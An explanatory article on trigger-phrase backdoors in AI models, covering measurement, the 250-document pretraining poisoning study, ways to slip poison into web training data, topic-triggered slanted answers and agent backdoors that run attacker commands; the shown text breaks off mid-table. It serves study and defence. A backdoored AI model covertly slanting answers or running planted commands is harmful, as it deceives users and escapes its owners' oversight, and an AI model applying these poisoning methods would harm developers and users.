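# Trigger-Phrase Backdoors in AI Models: Leaked Data, False Content and Unauthorised Actions

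## What a trigger-phrase backdoor is and how it is measured

A trigger-phrase backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in an AI system. The system works as its owner expects unless the input contains a chosen word, phrase or topic, called the trigger. The trigger makes the system carry out the payload, an action the attacker chose in advance, such as giving a false answer or passing a file to a stranger. Many triggers are odd strings that nobody would type by accident. Others, called semantic triggers, are ordinary words that users mention naturally, such as a company's name.

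The behaviour is usually encoded in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights contain no readable rule such as "if this phrase, then that answer".

The current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning dates from March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor poisoning attack as one that makes a model perform "an adversary-selected behaviour in response to inputs" that follow a particular backdoor pattern. This pattern is the trigger, an insertion into the input or a change to it that causes the behaviour. "Poisoning" means interference with training, through the data or the training process itself. An assistant with hidden instructions to behave differently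 when a certain phrase comes up looks the same to the user, but the definition excludes it because nobody trained it to behave that way.

According to the NIST glossary's entry on "trojans", the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the model's ordinary performance will suffer and users will grow suspicious. This requirement makes sense when the payload is conspicuous, but it fits less well when the payload is a mild slant that few people would notice.

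### How a model learns the condition

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A language model learns to name countries' capitals correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts a short, meaningless phrase before the question and changes the target answer to agree with whatever city the user suggested. After training, the model corrects the user's mistakes unless the phrase is present.

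A model learns to give the payload only when the phrase is present, rather than to mix the two behaviours, because this lowers the penalty that training minimises. Suppose the training set contains the same question twice, once plain with the normal answer and once with the phrase and the payload. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer. A model that ignores the phrase must give the payload the same probability *q* both times, so its total penalty is at least −ln(1 − *q*) − ln *q*, which has a minimum of about 1.39 at *q* = ½. A model that detects the phrase can bring the total close to zero. Training therefore pushes the weights towards detecting the phrase, which is the only difference between the two examples.

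Attackers rarely poison as much as half the training data. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes attacks that poison 1 per cent of the examples, while the clean examples preserve the model's normal behaviour. The average penalty for ignoring the trigger is then about 0.056 per example, compared with 0.69 when half the data is poisoned. This smaller penalty pushes the model less strongly towards learning the trigger, but training can remove it only if the model learns the trigger or memorises each poisoned example.

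A backdoor needs clean training examples as well as poisoned ones. If every example led to the payload, the model would learn to always produce it, and its owner would quickly notice. An attacker can also make the trigger more specific by training the model on decoys, which are phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but lead to honest answers. Khilar did this with some models. Without decoys, close variants of the trigger may well produce the payload too, a possibility Khilar also raises.

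### From stickers on signs to words in reviews

Research on backdoors in deep learning began with images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who pays an outside party to train a neural network, or who downloads a trained one. The user does not fully trust the supplier and accepts the network only if it reaches a set accuracy on withheld test data. The attacker must therefore reach that accuracy while making the network err on inputs with a secret property. Formally, a function *P* assigns 1 to every input that contains the trigger and 0 to every other input. The network's output must differ from that of an honestly trained network wherever *P* is 1.

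Their first test used images of handwritten digits, and one of the triggers was a single bright pixel in the corner. They had checked that this corner was always dark in the original images, so no clean image could set off the backdoor. To plant it, they added copies of training images with the pixel lit and the label changed. They tested 90 versions of the attack, one for each pairing of a true digit with a false label. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points compared with a network that had no backdoor, and at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images did not receive the false label. Some of the network's filters had become dedicated to detecting the trigger.

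The better-known test used traffic signs. When the trigger was a yellow square the size of a sticky note, the backdoored network classified 90.3 per cent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network without the backdoor. A picture of a bomb caused the same error on 94.2 per cent of marked signs but lowered accuracy on clean images by almost three percentage points. Gu and colleagues then put a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

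*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) extended word triggers to language models that other people download and adapt. This is harder for the attacker because the victim fine-tunes the published weights, training them further on a smaller dataset of their own, which can overwrite the backdoor. Rare words make good triggers because they hardly occur in the victim's data, so fine-tuning barely changes what the model has learned about them. The triggers were five two-letter strings, such as "cf". In the main tests, inserting one of them into a negative film review always made the model classify it as positive. The model's accuracy on untouched reviews was 92.3 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for a model without the backdoor. When the victim fine-tuned with a higher learning rate, meaning larger adjustments at each step, the attack's success rate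 fell to 65 per cent.

They also replaced the rare strings with the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. Again, the model classified every negative review that contained one of the names as positive, while its accuracy on clean reviews was 92 per cent. Strangers mention these companies in their own reviews, so the backdoor works without further effort from the attacker, whereas a rare string is useful only to someone who knows it.

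### Three measures

Three quantities describe how well a backdoor works and how well it hides:

- **Attack success rate** = P(payload | trigger): triggered inputs that produce the payload, divided by all triggered inputs.
- **False activation rate** = P(payload | no trigger): untriggered inputs that produce the payload anyway, divided by all untriggered inputs.
- **Clean performance**: the score on ordinary tasks without the trigger, most simply correct answers divided by all answers.

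The vertical bar means "given". The two usual measures in the literature are attack success rate and clean accuracy. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) writes them as ratios of counts, and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) defines them similarly. With these measures, false activations show up only indirectly, as a drop in clean accuracy, and a small number of them causes no visible drop.

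In a hypothetical test of a backdoored customer-service model, a tester who knows the trigger sends 1,000 prompts that contain it and gets the payload 960 times. The tester also sends 20,000 prompts without the trigger and gets the payload 6 times. The model answers 1,740 of 2,000 ordinary questions correctly, down from 1,752 before the tampering.

- Attack success rate: 960 / 1,000 = 96 per cent.
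- False activation rate: 6 / 20,000 = 0.03 per cent.
- Clean performance: 1,740 / 2,000 = 87.0 per cent, down from 87.6.

A backdoor that fires on 0.03 per cent of prompts without the trigger can still misfire often in a heavily used model. Suppose the model handles a million prompts a day and the trigger occurs in ten of them. The backdoor then fires about 9.6 times on the trigger and about 300 times without it, so only 3 per cent of the payloads come from the trigger. Customers would complain long before the attacker got much use out of the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues avoid common words as triggers for this reason, since such words would set off the payload on unrelated text and make the attack easy to detect.

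A high attack success rate means little without the other figures. In the same study, a simple poisoning method flipped 97.1 per cent of spam messages to "not spam", but the filter's overall score on clean mail fell from 99.0 to 41.0, too low for anyone to keep using it. A more careful method kept the clean score at 98.8 but flipped only 57.8 per cent. The backdoor also does not cause every success. Inserting the trigger strings into reviews led an untampered model to misread 4.2 per cent of them, and the yellow square alone lowered the clean sign detector's average accuracy from 90.0 to 82.0 per cent. A fair test therefore compares the backdoored model with a clean model on the same triggered inputs.

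Studies also differ in how they decide whether the payload appeared. This is easy to check in a classification task, but free text needs a judge. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the model turns rude or aggressive or, in another version, when it refuses without a valid reason. It uses strong language models as a practical substitute for human graders. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* counts an output as a success when its automatic similarity score passes 0.85. Success rates of 95 per cent in two different studies may therefore measure rather different things.

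The attack success rate is also measured only when the trigger is present, and somebody or something has to put it there. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes an attack in which the trigger appears in one of the model's own earlier answers. The chance of harm over a whole conversation is then the chance that the trigger appears multiplied by the attack success rate. If the trigger appears in half of all conversations and the success rate is 96 per cent, the backdoor delivers its payload in 48 per cent of all conversations.

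### Why ordinary testing misses an unknown trigger

The tester of the invented model knew the trigger. An owner who merely suspects a backdoor does not, and the simplest thing to do is to try inputs and watch. Let the trigger be some sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible sequences is

50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 125,000,000,000,000,

or 125 trillion. A test set of a million prompts, each with a different three-word sequence, covers one in 125 million of them. Longer prompts help less than one might hope: a prompt of 100 words contains 98 overlapping three-word sequences, and a million such prompts without a single repetition would still cover less than a millionth of the total. At a thousand short prompts a second, trying every sequence would take almost 4,000 years.

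Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The trigger in Khilar's worked example is four tokens long, and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible triggers of that length.

These counts treat all sequences as equally likely, which somewhat overstates how hard a trigger is to find. A natural phrase or a famous name is far more likely to turn up in a test set than a random string. A one-word trigger leaves only 50,000 candidates, which a million prompts could cover twenty times over. Kurita and colleagues tried such a search on their own models, inserting every word of the vocabulary in turn and recording how often it flipped the result. The triggers stood out as rare words with very high flip rates in the models for film reviews and offensive language. They were harder to pick out in the spam filter, where the backdoor worked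 less well. The researchers expected that triggers of several words would require better defences.

Even if a test prompt happens to contain the trigger, the owner may not notice the payload. If the owner checks only the average score, as the user in the BadNets scenario does, one wrong answer in a million prompts lowers accuracy by only 0.0001 percentage points. If a million prompts produce no payload, we can be 95 per cent confident that the payload rate on prompts of that kind is below about three in a million. This limits P(payload | no trigger), but P(payload | trigger) could still be 100 per cent.

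### What a backdoor is not

Several other attacks produce similar headlines, and the defences against them differ.

In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction is in the text that the model reads. An application combines trusted instructions and outside text into one input, and the model may obey the outside text. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account under this type of attack. A trained backdoor doesn't need a harmful instruction in the input. Its trigger can be a phrase that would have no particular meaning to an untampered model.

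A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's output, for example by asking the model to play a character who has no rules. The user exploits a gap left by safety training, so nobody needs to plant a backdoor beforehand. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker could use poisoned data to plant a trigger word that acts as a universal jailbreak.

Data poisoning, the placing of harmful examples in training data, does not always involve a trigger. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations, and users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. The damage was visible to everyone, and Microsoft took Tay down at once. If Tay had misbehaved only in response to a trigger phrase, the company would have seen much less evidence of the problem.

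Malicious code in a model file is conventional malware. For example, a downloaded file might run a program as soon as a computer loads it, before the model has received any prompt. Scanning the file for vulnerabilities can help against such code, but it will not reveal a backdoor in the weights. The NIST taxonomy acknowledges that defenders need new methods for those backdoors.

The distinction has also begun to matter for official incident reports. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, guidance that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026 covers AI agents (models connected to tools) that take significant actions nobody instructed. The guidance treats an intentionally backdoored model's actions as instructed, because an adversary directed them. Investigators would have to find the backdoor before they could apply this rule.

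### Four questions for every case

Success rate alone is a poor measure of a backdoor's practical danger, which also depends on who plants the backdoor, where they plant it, who supplies the trigger, and what the attacker gains. The comparison below covers these four points for the early experiments.

| | Marked stop signs (Gu and colleagues) | Spam filter (Kurita and colleagues) | Company names (Kurita and colleagues) |
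|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants it? | The party that trains the network | The publisher of downloadable weights | The publisher of downloadable weights |
| Where? | Training data, and so the weights | Weights | Weights |
| Who supplies the trigger? | The environment, once someone has marked the sign | The attacker, who writes the spam | Reviewers, unwittingly |
| What is gained? | A car may drive through a junction | Spam reaches the inbox | Criticism counts as praise |

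Where a backdoor is planted determines the access an attacker needs. Training data are the most open, since developers gather much of their text from the public web. In a joint experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger. Altering weights requires control of a copy of the model, which anyone can have if the model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are free to download. The attacker must then persuade others to use the altered copy. Some backdoors survive the further training those users apply, including safety training, as in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment. Hidden instructions and consulted documents lie outside the model, so the attacker must be able to change the application's setup, or a page or file that the system will read.

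The source of the trigger determines who can set off the payload and when. An attacker who must supply the trigger needs a way to get text to the model, and can then choose when to set off the payload. If unwitting users supply it, the attacker needs no contact with the system after planting the backdoor, but gives up control over when the payload runs and whom it affects. The trigger can also come from the environment, for example as a marked sign in a camera's view or a phrase in the model's own previous answer.

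The NIST taxonomy sorts attackers' aims into disrupting a service, corrupting its output, obtaining private information and getting round restrictions on use. The early experiments all corrupt an output, the label a model assigns to a sign or a message. An attacker can gain considerably more from a language model that holds private text or can operate tools.

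## Planting a trigger through public training data: the 250-document experiment

In the early experiments, the attacker trained the network or published its weights. An outsider can do neither with a company's own language model, but anyone can publish text on the web that may end up in its pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary documents. In the joint experiment mentioned earlier, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents such an attacker would need. For one simple backdoor, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, whatever the size of the model.

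### 72 models and one rare string

The trigger was a short, rare string, and the payload was gibberish output. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of randomly drawn tokens. The researchers chose this payload, a form of denial of service, because they could measure it immediately after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, for example, can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

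The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a computing budget efficiently. The smallest model read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. To separate the effects of model size and data quantity, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, giving eight pairings of model and dataset. For each pairing, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

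Success meant a rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. If the model gave the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random tokens score higher than fluent prose. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text is noticeably worse by then.

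None of the models that received 100 documents acquired a working backdoor. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model's ordinary continuations had a perplexity below about 30, so after a rise of 200 the typical probability of a token fell from at least 3 per cent to less than half a per cent. The rise is an average over prompts, so it doesn't show what share of them produced gibberish, as an attack success rate would.

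"Near-constant" is a fair description of the results, though the effect of 250 documents varied somewhat with model size. In the charts published with Anthropic's own account of the experiment, the smallest model's perplexity starts to climb last, about three-quarters of the way through training, and ends about 240 above normal. For the two largest models, it starts to climb a little after halfway and reaches 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes nearly coincide, and the climb begins after the model has trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The minimum number needed is probably not much above 100, but the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250.

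### Why a fixed number matters

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The 250 documents make up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data (420,000 of 260 billion tokens). For the 600-million-parameter model, they make up 0.0035 per cent, about 22 times as large a share.

Earlier research had assumed that an attack's success depended on the share of training data that was poisoned. The gibberish payload comes from a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which gave the attacker control of 0.1 per cent of the training data. The last column below shows how many 1,680-token documents would make up that share.

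| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

An attacker needs the same few hundred documents even when developers train larger models on more text, and collecting that text from more sources gives the attacker more places to leave them. One person can write 250 documents, or have a language model write them, in an afternoon. If attackers instead had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, they would need more documents as the dataset grew, so training on more text would give developers protection.

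### Why clean text hardly dilutes the poison

A plausible explanation comes from how training works. The model reads examples in batches, and after each batch, training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors on that batch, which is called a gradient step. Clean documents that don't contain the trigger have little effect on what the model predicts after it, so what the model learns from one poisoned document can largely persist until the next one, even if millions of clean documents lie in between.

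A second set of experiments led Souly and colleagues to a more specific hypothesis. They used Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published copies from many points in training, and resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway mark. This time the backdoor was meant to make the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack success rate again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share.

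The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a large part of a batch, up to half of it. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, a hypothesis they leave for others to test. A batch in these runs held 1,024 examples, so 500 poisoned examples would influence 500 steps if they arrived one per batch, but only one step if they all arrived in the same batch. Documents scattered across the web would rarely end up in the same batch, so for a realistic attacker the number of documents and the number of steps would be almost the same.

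The Pythia runs also show that 250 is not a universal threshold. In one variant, the researchers fed the model batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, and it learned the German switch after about four batches, or about 4,000 examples.

Theorists have also started to look for an explanation. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derived exact formulas for a single artificial neuron that learns from partly poisoned data. They found that the ability to learn nonlinear features, which makes neural networks useful, also lets a weaker trigger succeed when the poisoned share is small. The result fits the experiments, but a single neuron is far simpler than a language model.

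### Near misses and fine-tuning

In the German experiment, Souly and colleagues also tested phrases that looked similar to the trigger and recorded how often the model stayed in English. With most poisoning mixtures, it almost always did. After training on fully poisoned batches, some similar phrases also made the model switch to German, but further clean training soon corrected this. The poisoning never affected responses to prompts without any such phrase.

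In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For every poisoned example, the dataset also contained a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. When given phrases that resembled the trigger, it behaved correctly 93 per cent of the time.

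The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the German switch, the attack success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. A curve fitted to these results is

attack success rate = (2 / *n*)^(0.9^*β*),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so it is better to read this as a description of a very flat trend than as a law.

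Other settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80 per cent rose from 20 to 90. An outsider can't control the learning rate and usually doesn't know what it is.

### How long the backdoor lasts

A document on the web may reach the model early in pretraining, with most of the clean text still to come. Souly and colleagues therefore continued to train several of the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, and the researchers could not explain why. In one run, where the model had seen five poisoned batches in a training schedule of 143,000, the decline was roughly logarithmic, fast at first and then increasingly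 slow.

Training against the payload itself worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the attack success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. The researchers used this to represent the safety training that companies give their models. The test favoured the defender, because the researchers knew the payload and chose examples to counter it, which someone trying to remove an unknown backdoor could not do. Still, their own pretraining backdoors did not survive the training, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished assistant.

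### Getting the documents into the training set

The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data of all 72 models. Anthropic considers this harder for a real attacker than producing enough documents, and points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

The main evidence on this step comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which describes two ways to poison public training data. One exploits the fact that many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. They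 bought a few domains from each of ten such datasets, served no images, and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own computers, replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

The second route, for text, is to edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot is taken. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever a page contained when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could predict when that would happen for each article. Souly and colleagues cite the Carlini team's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens in this way, which would come to about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. In the largest experiment, which used 260 billion tokens, the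 same share would be about 700 million tokens, more than 1,600 times as many as 250 documents contain.

Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose and found none. They also warned the maintainers of the ten datasets, six of which now follow their advice on file fingerprints, which reveal whether an image has changed since the list was made. For Wikipedia, they proposed copying pages in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them.

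Most pretraining text comes from neither source, however, but from general crawls of the web, and developers discard much of what they crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of an attacker's text would get through if the attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. They scanned some 182,000 crawled pages and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They then simulated the posting, to avoid polluting real sites, and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, a later version of Dolma. In 71.9 per cent of cases the comment survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the surviving pages passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is then

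0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have a comment section. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. Their estimate may well be too favourable to the attacker because it ignores websites' behind-the-scenes spam protection. The simulated comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the poisoned documents used to train the 72 models, and nobody has shown that 250 documents with so little poisoned text would be enough.

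Rewriting the training data can also remove gibberish poison. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before they train on them, and in tests by Graf and colleagues this removed the gibberish. About two-thirds of the false claims they tested survived, because a paraphrase keeps the claim.

### Does the result hold for a harmful payload?

Random text is about the simplest payload a model could learn, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern extends to larger models and more harmful behaviour.

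In the closest test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned only the pretraining text. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, and they justify this lenient standard by arguing that an attacker would get many chances.

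With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived all the clean training that followed. One trigger was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which can occur on a user's machine without the attacker's help. It worked on 92.7 per cent of prompts in the largest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 13.1 per cent in the smallest. Another trigger, a rare string hidden in unrelated text that the agent had to read, worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts in the largest model. Documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose were much more effective than imitation chat transcripts, which makes the poison harder to filter by format.

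These results neither confirm nor refute the fixed number, because all three models read the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents and their share were the same for each. They do show that a harmful payload can take much more poisoned text than gibberish does. Hu and colleagues also trained the largest model with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as trigger. These shorter documents came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that made the earlier models produce gibberish. In that single training run, the command appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent in a matching run at the full dose. This is a far weaker backdoor, though it might be enough for an attacker with many victims.

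Fine-tuning studies from 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, though the thresholds vary widely. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that hidden tool calls never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives thresholds of 23 examples for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 for one with 7 billion, based partly on single runs. It is therefore safer to say that the number needed hardly grows with the dataset than to give a particular number.

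It is less clear whether larger models also retain backdoors better. They did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one brand over another without any trigger. After instruction training, their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of that preference, while their two largest kept less than 15 per cent. Both findings may be right, because the payloads are so different.

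### The four questions

| | Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Command on the user's computer (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Who plants it? | Anyone whose text gets into the training set | Anyone whose text gets into the training set |
| Where? | Pretraining documents | Pretraining documents |
| Who supplies the trigger? | The attacker, in a prompt or a page the model reads | The attacker, for the rare string; the user, for the file path |
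| What is gained? | The model fails on chosen text | Control of the user's computer |

The gibberish backdoor gives an attacker no data or money. Anthropic's example of a use is putting the trigger on a website so that a model outputs gibberish when it retrieves the page. This might appeal to a site owner who wants to keep language models away from an archive, or to someone who wants a rival's product to look unreliable. Either would have to publish the poisoned documents and then wait, perhaps for many months, for a developer to train and release a model. They could find out whether the attack had worked only by giving that model the trigger.

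## Names and topics as triggers: slanted answers, false claims and insecure code

Kurita and colleagues used company names as triggers, which reviewers mentioned unwittingly, but the backdoor's only effect was to mislabel the review. A chatbot writes whole answers, so a backdoor can change what it tells people about a subject, and anyone who innocently asks about that subject sets it off.

### An instruction nobody typed

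Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, introduced the idea of a model that acts on a hidden instruction whenever a topic comes up. The attacker chooses a trigger scenario, such as "discussing Joe Biden", and a virtual prompt, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The virtual prompt never appears in the input. If *X* is the set of all requests that fit the scenario and *p* is the virtual prompt, the backdoored model *M* should behave like this:

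*M*(*x*) = the normal response to *x* followed by *p*, if *x* is in *X*;

*M*(*x*) = the normal response to *x*, otherwise.

A user who asks the backdoored model for an analysis of Biden's health care plan gets the answer a normal model would give if asked for a negative analysis.

The attack targets instruction tuning, the fine-tuning stage in which a model learns to answer requests. Developers often download the examples for this stage or pay others to write them, so an attacker could publish a dataset or work as an annotator. Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question about the topic with a slanted answer. The examples don't mention the virtual prompt, but the slanted answers all follow it, so the model learns to behave as if it were there.

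Yan and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 instruction examples. Their virtual prompt asked for a subtly more negative tone. They asked each model 200 new questions about Biden and had ChatGPT classify the answers as positive, neutral or negative. The clean model gave no negative answers. After training with 52 poisoned examples, 0.1 per cent of the data, the model answered negatively 40 per cent of the time. With 26 poisoned examples the share was 26 per cent, and with 520 it rose only to 44.5 per cent. Adding more made no further difference. Some questions leave little room for a slant, such as which president Biden served under.

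Clean Alpaca gave negative answers only 11 per cent of the time when the researchers typed the instruction directly into the prompt. Poisoning had a stronger effect than this explicit instruction because the small model was not very good at following instructions.

With 520 poisoned examples per topic, the slant stayed largely within the chosen topic:

| Topic attacked | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, backdoored model | Most similar topic tested, clean → backdoored |
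|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | Kamala Harris: 0% → 1.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | DeepMind: 6.2% → 11.5% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | Euthanasia: 7.3% → 10.2% |

The last column serves as a false activation rate for a topic trigger. Abortion was the hardest topic to slant. Yan and colleagues suspect this is because pretraining had already exposed the model to so much text about it, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new topic.

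The owner's usual tests would miss all this. GPT-4 rated answers to general requests 5.1 out of 10 on average for the clean model and 5.0 for the model with the Biden backdoor. On questions about Biden, the rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3, but an owner would see this only if they tested that topic. The researchers read the slanted answers themselves and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

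In a second experiment, the trigger was any request for Python code and the payload was a harmless line that printed a message. After training with 520 poisoned examples, the model included the line in 39.6 per cent of its solutions to Python problems and in 3 per cent of its answers about Java, another programming language. This payload was harder to teach than a negative tone, as it began to work only at about 260 examples. It also worked less well on a larger model with 13 billion parameters. By contrast, in tests using a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 40.5 per cent at 65 billion.

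### Diluting and filtering the poison

Adding clean text hardly weakened the attack in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but clean text about Biden contains the trigger, and adding it had a large effect. When Yan and colleagues added as many honest examples about Biden as there were poisoned ones, the share of negative answers fell from 44.5 to 21.5 per cent, and with twice as many it fell to 13 per cent. The original Alpaca data had only seven requests that mentioned Biden. An attacker does best with a topic that the training data barely covers, and a developer can't prepare honest examples for every topic someone might want to slant.

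As a defence, Yan and colleagues recommend filtering out low-quality training examples. A slanted answer responds to an instruction that is missing from the question, so it often looks like a poor answer. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every training example and discarded those with low ratings. For the negative Biden backdoor, this reduced the poisoned share of the data from 1 per cent to 0.15 per cent, leaving about 14 of the 520 poisoned examples. The slant then dropped to about the level of a clean model.

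The filter was much worse at removing positive poisoned examples. In the version that made answers about Biden more positive, about 106 of the 520 poisoned examples survived, and they made up a slightly larger share of the data after filtering than before. The clean model already gave positive answers to 82.5 per cent of these questions, so the filter probably didn't rate slightly warmer answers as inaccurate. The filter also discarded 82 per cent of the whole dataset, nearly all of it clean.

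Asking the finished model to avoid bias had almost no effect on Alpaca. It helped more with a backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo, where negative answers fell from 29 to 12 per cent, but only 0.5 per cent of a clean version's answers were negative.

### Triggers chosen by an agent

Yan and colleagues chose their topics and virtual prompts by hand. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automated most of this work with a language-model agent. The agent receives a subject and a payload, picks a natural phrase as the trigger, writes poisoned examples, revises or discards the clumsy ones and fine-tunes the target model. One attack took about 21 minutes on a single processor and cost roughly 30 cents.

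In one task the model had to recommend McDonald's whenever a question contained the words "fast food". In another it had to claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company when asked about AI companies. The researchers mixed 1,000 clean examples with between 10 and 200 poisoned ones. They call these poisoning rates of 1 to 20 per cent, although 200 poisoned examples are about 17 per cent of the resulting 1,200. They tested each model on 50 new prompts.

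| Model | Names McDonald's, 10 / 200 poisoned examples | False AI claim, 10 / 200 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 61% / 96% | 25% / 98% |
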